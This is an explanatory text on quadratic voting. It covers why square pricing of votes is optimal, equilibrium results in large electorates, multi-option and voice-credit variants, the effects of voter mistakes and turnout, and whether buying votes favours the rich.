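The five voters pay 11 dollars in total. The group can divide each person's payment equally among the other four, as under the expected externality mechanism, without affecting how many votes anyone should buy. Each supporter pays 1 dollar and receives 2.50, while each opponent pays 4 and receives 1.75. The supporters lose the vote, but each gains 1.50 dollars from the payments.

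However, QV isn't strategyproof. The number of votes a voter should buy depends on how likely she thinks they are to change the outcome, and if she misjudges this, she will buy too many or too few.

### Other prices

If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, where *a* is greater than 1, a voter buys votes until *a* × *v*ᵃ⁻¹ = *pu*. The number she buys is then proportional to her value raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). The table shows the relative size of each side's vote total in the five-voter example.

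| Price of *v* votes | Votes are proportional to | Three supporters | Two opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | value squared | 300 | 800 | fails |
| *v*² | value | 30 | 40 | fails |
| *v*³ | square root of value | 9.5 | 8.9 | passes |
| *v*ᵃ, with *a* very large | the same for everyone | 3 | 2 | passes |

The result changes when *a* reaches about 2.7. People who care a lot get too little weight if the price rises too steeply and too much if it rises too gently. For example, if one opponent with 25 dollars at stake faced the three supporters, the proposal ought to pass, because the supporters have 30 dollars at stake in total. With *a* = 1.5, however, the opponent would defeat it by 625 to 300.

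If *v* votes cost *v*^*a*, the voter who cares most decides the outcome as *a* approaches 1. At *a* = 1.1, someone who cares twice as much as her neighbour buys 1,024 times as many votes. When *a* is very large, anything less than one vote costs almost nothing and anything more is extremely expensive, so everyone buys about one vote, as under majority rule.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that no other kind of price works as well as the square. They consider any smooth price that is the same for both sides and under which each further vote costs at least as much as the one before. They require the side with the greater total value to win for any number of voters, any set of values and any *p*, provided that all voters agree on *p*.

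A case with equal stakes on both sides shows why only the square works. If one voter has 20 dollars at stake and two voters on the other side have 10 each, she must buy exactly as many votes as the two of them together. Otherwise, the side with fewer votes would still lose if its members cared a cent more, even though it should then win. The same holds for any other amounts that balance, so votes must be proportional to value. The price of the last vote must then be proportional to the number of votes, which is true only of the square and its multiples, such as 10*v*².

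In a large electorate, the price doesn't have to be exactly quadratic. Each person buys only a tiny fraction of a vote, so only the price of tiny fractions matters, as Eguia and Xefteris point out in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* (2021). For a hundredth of a vote, *v*² + *v*⁴ is almost the same as *v*², so it works about as well.

Eguia and Xefteris describe a price by its *elasticity*, the cost per vote of buying slightly more divided by the average cost per vote so far. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, the elasticity is always *a*. For other prices, they use the elasticity when purchases are close to zero. They prove that a large group almost always chooses as if it had raised each person's value to the power 1/(elasticity − 1) and added up the results. In one of their examples, a quarter of the population would pay 10 each to pass a proposal and the rest would pay 1 each to stop it.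 The quarter wins if the elasticity is below about 3.1.

The square is therefore the right price for a group that wants the greatest total value. A group that wants a compromise between adding up values and counting each person equally could charge the cube of the number of votes.

### Where the idea came from

Economists first used quadratic prices to choose quantities, such as how much to spend on parks. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, trace the idea to *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* by Ledyard and Groves (1977). Ledyard and Groves designed a tax scheme that leads to an efficient outcome even though people can understate what they want. But their analysis assumed that people knew one another's preferences.

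A few years later, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points. As Tideman and Plassmann describe the scheme, the government proposes an amount of each public good, and every citizen divides a fixed number of points among the goods. She can raise or lower each amount by the square root of the points she spends on it. With 25 points, for example, she could spend 16 to add four units of parks and 9 to remove three units of roads. The government adds up everyone's changes, announces the new amounts and asks again, until the changes cancel out. Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that this would lead to the efficient amounts even if preferences were private.

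Voters usually choose between two options, though, not between quantities. Weyl proposed QV for such choices in 2012, and Goeree and Zhang independently proposed a closely related mechanism in *Electoral Design* (2012). Their paper shows that when neither option is the favourite beforehand, the total loss from using majority rule grows without limit as the number of voters increases.

Goeree and Zhang's price is what the expected externality mechanism charges in a large electorate. That mechanism charges a voter the average loss that her report would cause the others. Suppose that without her the other side is equally likely to win by any small amount, with a chance of one in a thousand for each dollar. If she reports 20 dollars, she has a 2 per cent chance of changing the outcome, and the others then lose 10 dollars on average, so her charge is 20 cents. Doubling her report to 40 dollars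 doubles both her chance of changing the outcome and the others' average loss when she does, so her charge quadruples to 80 cents.

To set this price, the government has to know how many voters there are and how widely their values vary. Under QV it needs neither fact, because votes only have to be proportional to values, not equal to them.

### What happens in a large electorate

The simple argument for QV assumes that *p* is the same for everyone. This cannot be exactly true, because a voter who buys many votes changes how close the result is likely to be. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl drop the assumption and work out each voter's *p* from what the others do.

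Lalley and Weyl's model has two options and *N* voters who pay in money. Each voter knows her own value but nobody else's. The values are drawn independently from a single bounded distribution that everyone knows. Each voter tries to maximize her expected value minus what she pays. They also smooth the result, so that near a tie the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other. They suggest this could represent a narrow winner who needs support from some of the losers, or a recount that might reverse the result.

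They measure inefficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the group always chooses the option with the greater total value, 1/2 if the group does as well as a coin toss, and 1 if it always chooses wrongly. They prove that inefficiency tends to 0 as *N* grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes. Voters' behavior in equilibrium depends on their average value, counting support as positive and opposition as negative.

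If the average is zero, neither side is the favourite, and nearly everyone buys votes in proportion to her value. The number each person buys shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −1/4. To see why, suppose everyone buys *b* votes per dollar of value. Most votes for and against cancel out, leaving a lead roughly proportional to *b*√*N*. The chance that one more vote changes the result is then proportional to 1/(*b*√*N*). But *b* is proportional to that chance, so *b*² is proportional to 1/√*N*. If the electorate grows 10,000 times larger, each person buys a tenth as many votes and pays a hundredth as much.

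If the average isn't zero, the equilibrium is much stranger. Suppose the average voter gains from a proposal and no voter can lose more than 100 dollars from it. The supporters almost certainly have more at stake in total, so they may see little point in buying votes. But if they led by only 5 votes, any opponent with more than about 25 dollars at stake could profitably buy enough votes to defeat the proposal alone. Many would, and the lead would disappear. If the supporters led by 20 votes, defeating the proposal would cost about 400 dollars and nobody would try, so the supporters would have no reason to buy so many votes. If a narrow win counts almost as much as a wide one, the lead therefore settles at about 10 votes, whether ten thousand people vote or ten million.

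With a lead of 10, only an opponent who would lose almost exactly 100 dollars finds it worthwhile to overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an *extremist*. If there is one, she defeats the proposal alone, however much everyone else loses. But the probability that there is one is of order 1/*N*, so it falls to about a tenth when the electorate is ten times larger. This small risk also gives the supporters a reason to buy votes. Every voter who is not an extremist buys a number of votes of order 1/*N*, roughly in proportion to their value.

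Ten million real people are unlikely to behave like this, with one side leading by just ten votes. The theorem shows that a large group of self-interested voters can make efficient decisions when votes have quadratic prices, but it isn't a realistic forecast of an election.

Lalley and Weyl's text of January 2018 doesn't prove how quickly inefficiency disappears when the average value is zero. They conjecture that it is about

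*μ*₃² / (16*σ*⁶*N*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the values and *μ*₃ is the average of their cubes, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl state more broadly that under appropriate conditions the losses generally fall in proportion to 1/*N*. That fits the case with extremists, since the probability of an extremist falls at the same rate. For evenly balanced votes, the January text offers only the conjecture.

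These results all concern large groups. For smaller ones, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical calculations by Weyl and Bharat Chandar, in which QV rarely lost more than a few per cent of the possible benefit, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it.

### More than two options

When there are three or more options and people can only buy votes in favour, QV has the familiar problem that people abandon options they expect to lose. If everyone expects a race between A and B, votes for C seem wasted, so nobody buys them, even if C has the greatest total value. Any two options could become the front-runners in this way.

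Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, solve this by letting people buy votes against options as well as for them. For each option, a voter pays an amount proportional to the square of the number of votes she buys for or against it, and the other voters share her payment. A lottery then picks the winner, with each option's chance proportional to *e*<sup>*V*</sup>, where *V* is its votes in favour minus its votes against. An option that is 3 votes ahead of its only rival is about 20 times as likely to win, and one that is 10 votes ahead is about 22,000 times as likely.

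They prove that as the group grows, the probability of choosing the efficient option approaches 1 and each person's payment approaches zero. As in Lalley and Weyl's model, the proof assumes that values are independent and that voters know how those values are distributed. It also assumes that no two options have the same average value.

Suppose voters on average value A most, then B, then C. A voter buys votes against C if she expects something better to win in its place. On average people expect this, so C gets more votes against it than for it, while A gets more for it than against it. In a large group, this puts A so far ahead of C that C has practically no chance. If B doesn't win, then A almost certainly will, and the average voter prefers A to B. So B also gets more votes against it than for it, and A wins.

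In an example from Eguia and colleagues, 300 people choose among three options. About half value the options at 3, 2 and 0, and the rest value them at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option has the greatest total value, but it is nobody's favourite, so it gets no votes in an ordinary election where everyone votes sincerely. When votes have quadratic prices and people can vote against options as well as for them, the middle option wins more than 96 per cent of the time.

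The lottery also solves the problem of extremists. Even a large lead leaves some doubt about the result, so people always have some reason to buy more votes, and the lead keeps growing with the size of the group instead of settling at about 10. In a large enough group, no single voter would find it worthwhile to overturn the lead. In a smaller group, however, the lottery sometimes picks the wrong option.

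An earlier paper by Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, *A New Consensus Protocol*, also proved that the vote totals rank the options from most to least valued. That ranking would be useful to a group that wanted a list of priorities and not just a winner.

Eguia and colleagues warn that the method may be inefficient in small groups or when people's preferences are correlated, and that voters can collude. They don't recommend it for democratic elections, because willingness to pay depends on wealth. They think their results are more relevant to large groups of firms, such as the 300,000 members of the US Chamber of Commerce.

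### Voice credits instead of money

Voice credits keep differences in wealth from affecting the vote, but they change what the theory guarantees. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl assume that voters can save credits for so many later decisions that each credit is worth the same to its owner however many she has left. Under this assumption, she weighs the cost of another vote as she would with money, and the option with the greater total value in credits wins.

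But a credit may be worth more to one person than to another. Someone who cares strongly about every decision has many good uses for her credits, so she values each one highly and is no more willing to spend it than anyone else is. Lalley and Weyl address this by assuming that the group considers its distribution of credits fair and therefore regards the outcome with the greatest total value in credits as the best. Their standard of efficiency then depends on how the group distributed the credits, whereas with money they measured efficiency by what people would pay.

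The assumption about saving also fails if voters have a fixed budget for a short list of decisions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that this is arguably the most likely form of QV in practice and offers what it describes as the first formal model of it.

A voter has 100 credits to spend on two proposals, worth $30 and $40 to her, and an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on either. If votes cost the square of their number, she should buy 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, for 36 and 64 credits. If each vote cost one credit, she would do best to spend all 100 on the second. Her votes under quadratic pricing therefore show how much more she values the second proposal, not just that she prefers it.

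Someone to whom the proposals were worth only 3 and 4 dollars would also buy 6 votes and 8. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) gives the general formula for a budget of one token. With a budget of *B* credits, it becomes

votes on an issue = √*B* × value of that issue / √(sum of the squares of all her values)

Doubling all of a voter's values leaves her votes unchanged, so, like other equal vote budgets, credits reveal only relative intensity.

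Like bonus votes, credits can therefore lead to the wrong decision even if everyone votes as the theory predicts. In the earlier case, where a second proposal would be worth 5 dollars to each of the three supporters and cost each of the two opponents 30, the group should reject both proposals. If the five voters pay in money and everyone faces the same *p*, the first proposal fails by 40 to 30 and the second by 60 to 15.

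Now each of them gets 100 credits instead. The supporters care twice as much about the first proposal as about the second, so each buys about 8.9 votes for the first and 4.5 for the second. The opponents care more about the second, so each buys about 8.3 votes against it and 5.5 against the first. The second proposal still fails, by 16.6 votes to 13.4. The first passes by 26.8 to 11.1, although its opponents have more at stake in total.

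## What happens when quadratic voters are uninformed, mistaken or absent?

When voters pay in money, the case for quadratic voting assumes that everyone votes, that each voter knows what winning is worth to her, and that voters agree about *p*, the amount by which one more vote raises a side's chance of winning. Real electorates are unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

### Why people vote at all

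Suppose a voter has 10,000 dollars at stake in an election, and one more vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) calculate in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that she should buy 0.005 votes, which would cost a four-hundredth of a cent. Her expected gain after paying is also a four-hundredth of a cent, too little to justify a trip to the polls. Under majority rule her vote would be worth one cent to her, so self-interest can't explain why people vote under that system either. Kaplow and Kominers conclude that most people vote for other reasons, such as civic duty or wanting to tell friends that they voted.

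If those reasons are unrelated to what people want from the election, the number who stay at home hardly matters, because the people who vote are a fair sample. Absences can distort the result when one side stays at home more than the other. If one of the two opponents in the five-voter group is away, the supporters have 30 dollars at stake against the remaining opponent's 20, and the proposal passes. At best, QV leads to the efficient outcome for the people who take part.

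QV could also change who votes. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that the calculations it requires would deter some people from voting, and that having to pay might weaken the feeling that voting is a duty. They can only speculate about which side would lose more voters.

If self-interest did decide who votes, people with strong preferences would have far too much weight. A voter with value *u* buys *pu*/2 votes, so her expected gain after paying is

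*pu* × *pu*/2 − (*pu*/2)² = *p*²*u*²/4

Someone who cares twice as much therefore gains four times as much from voting. In a large electorate where only people who find voting very little trouble turn out, she is four times as likely to vote and buys twice as many votes if she does. People like her cast eight times as many votes on average, so average votes are proportional to the cube of value.

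If a large electorate has three supporters of a proposal for every two opponents, and each supporter would gain 10 dollars while each opponent would lose 12, the proposal should pass because gains exceed losses by 30 to 24. But under quadratic voting, the model counts the cube of each person's value, so the proposal fails by 3,456 to 3,000. Under majority rule, turnout in this model is proportional to value, so the proposal passes. Kaplow and Kominers don't think this matters much in practice, because the model also implies that hardly anybody votes.

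### How much a dutiful voter spends

Someone who has queued to vote out of civic duty will probably not spend as little as a four-hundredth of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers think she might spend a dollar instead, which buys one vote. Even a voter with 100,000 dollars at stake should spend only a quarter of a cent, so she might round up to a dollar too. If everyone spends a dollar, everyone gets one vote, and the result is the same as under majority rule.

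A minority of such voters could be enough to decide the result. Suppose a million people vote and a quarter of them, chosen at random, buy one vote each. With 250,000 votes already cast, another vote is very unlikely to matter. Kaplow and Kominers roughly estimate that if the other 750,000 people followed the theory and had $10,000 each at stake, they would buy 0.04 votes each, or 30,000 in total. Even if a tenth of them had $100,000 at stake, the total would be under 60,000.

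Some people would surely spend more when they care more, but a sensible rule of thumb can still give the wrong result. If people spend in proportion to how much they care, someone who cares twice as much spends twice as much, not the four times the theory requires. Her votes are then proportional to the square root of the value she places on the outcome. In the five-voter group, the proposal would pass by about 9.5 to 8.9, as it did when votes cost the cube of their number.

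Groups could also influence how much their members spend. If a religious leader persuades her followers to spend 10 dollars each, they cast about 3.2 votes apiece while other people cast one. Under majority rule, she could get more of them to the polls or change their minds, but she could not triple the votes of those who already agreed with her. Kaplow and Kominers suspect that this kind of influence could be the most important effect of adopting QV. The extra votes could equally reflect followers who care deeply about the issue or an effective leader.

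### When the two sides disagree about how close it is

Overestimating *p* has the same effect on a voter's purchases as caring more. In the five-voter group, the opponents have 40 dollars at stake and the supporters have 30, so the supporters win only if their estimate of *p* is more than 4/3 of the opponents'. For example, if the supporters think a vote adds 20 percentage points to their chance of winning and the opponents think it adds 14, the three supporters buy one vote each, the two opponents buy 1.4 each, and the proposal passes by 3 to 2.8.

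In a large electorate, *p* is so small that people could easily disagree about it by much more than this. Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, imagine a spending project whose beneficiaries think *p* is one in a million, while the taxpayers who would pay for it think *p* is two in a million. The taxpayers buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake, so they can defeat a project worth almost twice its cost. Goodman and Porter estimate that if the vote decides how much to spend, the group will spend too little and lose about 50 cents of benefit for every dollar it spends.

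Even careful voters can disagree in this way. Suppose the residents of a town think it equally likely that 50 or 60 per cent of them support a proposal. Each resident's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about the others, so a supporter should put the chance of an even split at about 45 per cent and an opponent at about 56. If votes matter only when the town is evenly split, opponents will buy 22 per cent more votes per dollar at stake than supporters. This is the *Bayesian underdog effect*, in which people on the side expected to lose have more reason to expect a close result.

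Weyl calculated the harm this does in several examples, using the scale on which a perfect rule scores 0 and a coin toss scores 50 per cent. The loss under QV never exceeded 5 per cent. The effect limits itself, because a side that gained too much from it would no longer be the underdog.

One example is based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage. Weyl assumed that 4 per cent of voters would pay an average of 34,000 dollars to defeat the ban, and everyone else an average of 5,000 dollars to support or oppose it. Support for the ban averaged 52 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The loss was 4 per cent under QV and 47 per cent under majority rule. But in another example, where values were spread symmetrically around an unknown average, majority rule lost nothing in a large group and QV lost up to 2.2 per cent.

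These figures are calculations for particular cases and depend on a conjecture about how large electorates behave. Weyl says he has not fully proved any of the results in his paper. He is about 75 per cent confident in those he calls conjectures and at least 90 per cent confident in those he calls claims.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that favour one side

Weyl's claims include several about voters who misjudge *p* at random. If neither side is the favourite, the loss in a large electorate approaches

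1/2 − 1 / (2√(1 + *s*²))

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's errors, as a fraction of the average estimate. If *s* is 0.5, the loss is about 5 per cent. Majority rule loses about 10 per cent in such evenly balanced contests when values follow a bell curve, and *s* would have to reach about 0.76 before QV did as badly.

When one side is the favourite, overestimating *p* can even help. Ordinary voters who overestimate their influence buy more votes, which makes it more expensive for an extremist in Lalley and Weyl's model to overturn the result.

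In one of Weyl's examples, making the electorate 100 times larger cuts the loss to a tenth if everyone judges *p* correctly, and to about a six-hundredth if people overestimate *p* by roughly enough to explain why they vote in presidential elections. People who buy votes partly for the satisfaction of expressing themselves also deter extremists, as long as this satisfaction is proportional to how much they care.

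All these results assume that a voter's error is unrelated to what she wants. Weyl acknowledges that QV would probably remain inefficient in large electorates if the two were linked, but he thinks such a link is unrealistic. Goodman and Porter think it is likely, because people learn about elections from groups such as unions and trade associations. These groups have reason to exaggerate how much each member's vote matters, and the better-organised side can do so more effectively.

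Goodman and Porter seem right about this. Weyl himself says that Republicans expected a closer presidential election in 2012 than Democrats did, so beliefs about closeness can differ by party. He attributes the difference to a rational underdog effect, which would keep it small, but party propaganda could create larger differences.

Voice credits don't solve the problem. The voter with 100 credits should buy 6 votes on the proposal worth 30 dollars to her and 8 on the one worth 40 dollars. But if she thinks a vote is twice as likely to matter on the first, she will buy about 8.3 votes on it and 5.5 on the second. Anyone who read her ballot as a measure of intensity would wrongly conclude that she cared more about the first.

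### When some voters know more than others

A voter may also be wrong about what winning is worth to her. *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang, 2021) shows how an informed minority can exploit this. In a simplified version of its model, a town votes on whether to audit its officials. In some years there is money to steal, and without an audit the officials gain 100 dollars in total while the taxpayers lose 200. The officials know whether there is money to steal in a given year, but the taxpayers know only that the chance is 40 per cent.

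The taxpayers therefore value an audit at 80 dollars. When there is money to steal, the officials have 100 dollars at stake and defeat the audit. When there is nothing to steal, they have no reason to vote, and the audit passes but achieves nothing. Under majority rule, the audit always passes because the taxpayers outnumber the officials.

The same thing could happen under any system that adds up what voters think is at stake. But when Liang tried a related game with small groups, QV and majority rule did about equally well, partly because some officials hardly opposed the audits.

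Unequal knowledge matters even when everyone wants the same thing, such as the best investment for a shared fund. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) compares QV with *linear voting*, in which every vote costs the same, and finds that QV can do worse because the rising price of votes can discourage better-informed voters from buying enough to convey what they know.

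For example, suppose three members of a fund vote on which of two investments to make. One is an expert who chooses the better investment 90 per cent of the time, and the other two each do so 60 per cent of the time, all independently. The expert spends 9 tokens on votes and the others spend 4 each. At one token per vote, the expert has 9 votes to their 8, so the fund chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. With quadratic prices, she has 3 votes and they have 2 each, so they outvote her whenever they both disagree with her, and the fund chooses correctly 79 per cent of the time. To outvote them, she would have to spend more than 16 tokens, although everyone would share the benefit.

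QV does better than linear voting if the person who spends the most knows the least. If the member who spends 9 tokens is right 60 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 90 per cent of the time, the fund chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time under linear voting and 92 per cent under QV. As Benhaim and colleagues conclude, the best system depends on how stakes and knowledge are distributed.

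One advantage of QV over giving everyone one vote is that people who are more certain can buy more votes. According to Liang, Posner and Weyl proved in 2017 that when voters share a goal, the best equilibrium under QV is better than the best one under ordinary voting. The proof doesn't show that voters would reach that equilibrium.

### How majority rule compares

Goodman and Porter argue that QV is no more likely than majority rule to produce efficient decisions. They think QV would help where majority rule neglects people with intense preferences, as it has on gay rights, but would do harm where organised interests such as government contractors already have too much influence. One reason is that people can spend money on persuading others as well as on buying votes. A rich supporter's tenth vote costs 19 dollars, so she may do better to spend that money on advertising that persuades other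 people to buy their first votes.

Goodman and Porter also argue that the time it takes to vote is a bigger problem under QV. In their example, 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal, one person would gain $100, and voting takes a dollar's worth of time. They say the proposal would pass under QV but fail under majority rule, because under majority rule each opponent would still gain a cent by voting. But an opponent would gain that cent only if her vote were certain to decide the result. Goodman and Porter assume a 1 in 25 chance of that, which makes her vote worth about 4 cents, so she would stay at home under majority rule too. The one supporter would vote under either system, and the proposal would pass under both.

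Neither majority rule nor QV gives people much reason to find out what is at stake. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) points out that under majority rule, a voter gains from learning more only if her ballot decides the result, which is unlikely, even though an informed vote can benefit everyone. The paper adds that VCG and QV don't account for the effort of becoming informed either.

But a voter choosing between two options under majority rule doesn't need to estimate *p* once she is in the voting booth. She can vote against an extreme proposal even if she is sure it will fail, because marking another box is free. Under QV, she might save her money for closer contests. Kaplow and Kominers warn that if nearly everyone did this on a long ballot, a small, organised group could pass a proposal that almost nobody else wanted.

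## Does buying votes favour the rich?

The most obvious objection to selling votes is that the rich can afford more of them. The five-voter example avoided this problem because everyone had the same income. When incomes differ, the amount a voter would pay to get the outcome she prefers depends on both how much the decision matters to her and how much a dollar matters to her.

Suppose a landlord and a cleaner would each gain 12 units of well-being, or *utility*, from a new bus route. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit to the landlord and 4 units to the cleaner, who needs it for groceries. He would pay up to 12 dollars for the route and she would pay up to 3, although it would do them equal good. In general,

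dollar value = utility at stake / marginal utility of money

where the *marginal utility of money* is the utility a person gets from one more dollar. Under QV, people buy votes in proportion to their dollar values, so the landlord buys four times as many as the cleaner. VCG mechanisms have the same bias, because they add up dollar values directly.

### When wealth changes the result

The philosophers who argued that legitimacy requires equal opportunity to influence decisions also modelled when this bias matters. They divided voters into a rich minority and a poor majority and compared two extreme cases.

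In the first case, preferences are independent of wealth. Suppose that a fifth of the rich and a fifth of the poor would each gain 20 units from a proposal, while everyone else would lose 4. With 25 rich voters and 75 poor ones, the gains are 400 units and the losses 320, so the proposal should pass, but majority rule rejects it by 80 to 20. If a dollar is worth one unit to the rich and four to the poor, the gains are worth $175 and the losses $140, so the proposal passes under QV. The rich buy more votes, but they split the same way as the poor, so their extra votes don't change which side wins. The philosophers prove that QV always chooses the option with the greatest total utility in this case.

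In the second case, the rich and the poor take opposite sides. Suppose each of the 25 rich voters would lose 9 units from a proposal and each of the 75 poor voters would gain 6.

| | Rich voters, against | Poor voters, for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 225 | 450 | should pass |
| Majority rule (votes) | 25 | 75 | passes |
| QV (dollar values) | 225 | 112.50 | fails |

The proposal should pass if each poor voter gains more than 3 units, because 75 times 3 is 225. Under QV it passes only if she gains more than 12, because her dollar value is a quarter of her gain. QV therefore gives the wrong result when the gain is between 3 and 12. Majority rule always passes the proposal, so it is wrong when the gain is below 3. If money mattered ten times as much to the poor, QV would be wrong for gains between 3 and 30.

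Which rule is better therefore depends on how often rich and poor disagree. Posner and Weyl point out that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, such as climate change, but they also cite evidence that the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side of any given issue.

### The price of large purchases

Posner and Weyl first argue that charging the square of the number of votes bought makes it very expensive for one person to dominate. If a thousand poor people buy one vote each for a dollar, a rich person must spend more than a million dollars to outvote them. They calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, could have bought only 50,000 votes with 2.5 billion euros, about half his fortune. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the total in a general election there.

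This assumes that everyone else buys a whole vote. In the earlier calculation, a self-interested voter with 10,000 dollars at stake bought only 0.005 votes. If other Italians each bought that many, Berlusconi's 50,000 votes would equal those of ten million people.

Quadratic pricing also does little to restrain a large group of rich people who agree. One person would have to pay 100 million dollars for 10,000 votes, but a thousand people could buy the same number, ten each, for 100,000 dollars in total. In the example with 100 voters, each rich voter buys only six times as many votes as each poor one, which is enough to defeat the proposal. Quadratic pricing makes votes proportional to the dollar value people place on the outcome, so it cannot correct for the effect of wealth on that value.

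A steeper price would reduce that effect. If votes cost the cube of their number, people buy them in proportion to the square root of the outcome's dollar value to them, and the proposal passes by about 92 to 75. But cubic pricing also gives too little weight to people who really care more, which is why it led to the wrong decision in the five-voter group, where everyone had the same income.

### Returning the money

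Under QV the rich at least pay for their influence, and the group can share the money equally. Posner and Weyl argue that very poor people, who often don't vote, would gain from this. Someone who doesn't care about a public project could spend her share on food instead of votes.

That may be true of people who have little at stake, but the 75 poor voters have a lot at stake. Suppose everyone expects each vote to raise her side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That is far too high for a group of 100, so it makes the payments unusually large. Each rich voter buys 0.9 votes for 81 cents, and each poor voter buys 0.15 votes for about 2 cents. After the group shares out the money, each poor voter has about 20 cents more than she started with, but she has lost a proposal worth $1.50 to her. In a large electorate, the payments would be much smaller relative to the stakes.

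The pivot mechanism would give the poor nothing. If any one rich voter were absent, the proposal would still fail by 216 dollars to 112.50, so no rich voter is pivotal and none pays.

Equal refunds also move money from people who care a lot to people who care little, even when the people who care little are richer. In the town that voted on ramps, each wheelchair user has 25 times as much at stake as each of her neighbours, so she would pay 625 times as much for votes. Most of that money would go to the neighbours.

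### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would say that a group should choose whatever people would pay most for, then help the poor through taxes. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, proved that this is best when a programme's total benefits are fixed and each person's share depends only on her income.

Kaplow (2004), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*, illustrates the argument with a larger police force that everyone values at 1 per cent of their income. The rich benefit most in dollars. But suppose the government also raises everyone's taxes by 1 per cent of income. Everyone is then as well off as before and has the same reason to work, because earning another 100 dollars brings a dollar's worth of extra protection and a dollar of extra tax.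 If the tax raises more than the extra police cost, the government can return the difference and make everyone better off.

The same method works for the 100 voters. The group could reject the proposal, tax each rich voter 9 dollars and give each poor voter 1.50. Everyone would then be exactly as well off as if the proposal had passed, and the group would have 112.50 dollars left to share.

This shows that passing the proposal is a wasteful way to help the poor, but that doesn't help them unless somebody pays the compensation. Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, argues that many efficient policies give more to the rich without making them pay for it, and he would support such policies only if the poor are compensated. Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that it makes little sense to call a policy biased if the rich both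 benefit from it and pay for it. This is a fair point about public spending that the rich fund, but in the example each rich voter pays at most 81 cents to avoid a loss of 9 dollars.

Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledge that real governments make decisions one at a time. They say that if decisions about taxes and programmes were completely independent, a group that wanted more equality should pursue it through both. They also note that richer people may accept housing subsidies for the poor more readily than cash grants. In *Democratic Law and Economics*, Liscow makes a similar argument about voters who think that the poor don't deserve free cash and that the rich deserve some of their income. Because these views limit redistribution through taxes, he thinks legal rules should usually redistribute too.

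Taxes are also an imperfect way to compensate people. Kaplow notes that people with the same income may value a park very differently, so a tax based on income will leave some of them worse off. Such a tax could not compensate the wheelchair users for losing the ramps without also paying neighbours who earn the same. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) study the related question of whether governments should redistribute by intervening in markets for goods as well as through income tax. Their case for leaving those markets alone also depends on how people's tastes differ.

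Compensation can also discourage work. Hylland and Zeckhauser's result doesn't hold if benefits depend on people's ability instead of their income, because someone could then earn less to avoid the extra tax and still keep the benefit. Estimates from American tax returns for 2012 suggest that, once such effects are counted, giving the poor a dollar costs the rich about 1.50 to 2 dollars. At that rate, the rich voters would pay between 169 and 225 dollars to compensate the poor voters for the proposal's defeat. The proposal itself would cost the rich voters 225 dollars, so compensation might be no cheaper than letting it pass.

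A group that also used QV to set taxes might never approve the compensation. A transfer of $112.50 gives the recipients as much as it costs the others, so the vote is tied, and even a small administrative cost would defeat the transfer.

Posner and Weyl see an advantage in this, because it stops the rich from voting themselves money. They imagine taking a dollar from everyone in the poorer half of the population and giving 50 dollars to everyone in the richest 1 per cent. Among 100 people, the one person who gains would buy at most seven votes, for 49 dollars, while the fifty who lose could easily defeat her by buying half a vote each. But if everyone thinks a vote is equally likely to matter, the theory predicts a tie, because the two sides have equal amounts at stake. Under majority rule, the transfer would lose by 50 to 1.

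Posner and Weyl expect QV to support some redistribution anyway, because the rich care about the poor and because people who don't know how much they will earn want insurance against poverty. They accept that if everyone already knew how lucky they would be, and decided how hard to work only after the vote, QV would favour abolishing redistributive taxes. Leaving redistribution to taxes therefore makes most sense if the group doesn't use QV to set them.

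### The influence money already buys

The rich already influence politics through donations, lobbying and advertising. According to Posner and Weyl, Berlusconi's wealth helped him win about half a dozen elections. Wealthy donors also helped pay for Central Park in New York and Millennium Park in Chicago in return for a say in their design. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would make this influence more transparent and send the money to other citizens instead of advertisers.

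They also expect QV to reduce political advertising. Campaigns now pursue undecided voters because their ballots count as much as anyone else's. Under QV, a person who barely cares would buy few votes even if an advertisement changed her mind, so campaigns would have less reason to pursue her.

But they would have more reason to pursue people who can afford many votes. As Goodman and Porter argued, a rich person may still prefer to spend some of her money on persuading others. QV would then add a second way for her to use her wealth. Posner and Weyl offer no measurements showing that the total influence of money would fall.

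### Charging by income

One remedy is to charge rich people more for the same number of votes. If an extra dollar matters four times as much to a poor voter as to a rich one, the group can charge her a quarter of the rich voter's price. Each further vote then costs her a quarter as much, so the poor voters in the example buy four times as many votes as before. The proposal passes by 450 to 225, in line with total utility. A VCG mechanism could achieve the same result by multiplying each poor voter's report by four and charging her a quarter of the weighted loss she causes the others.

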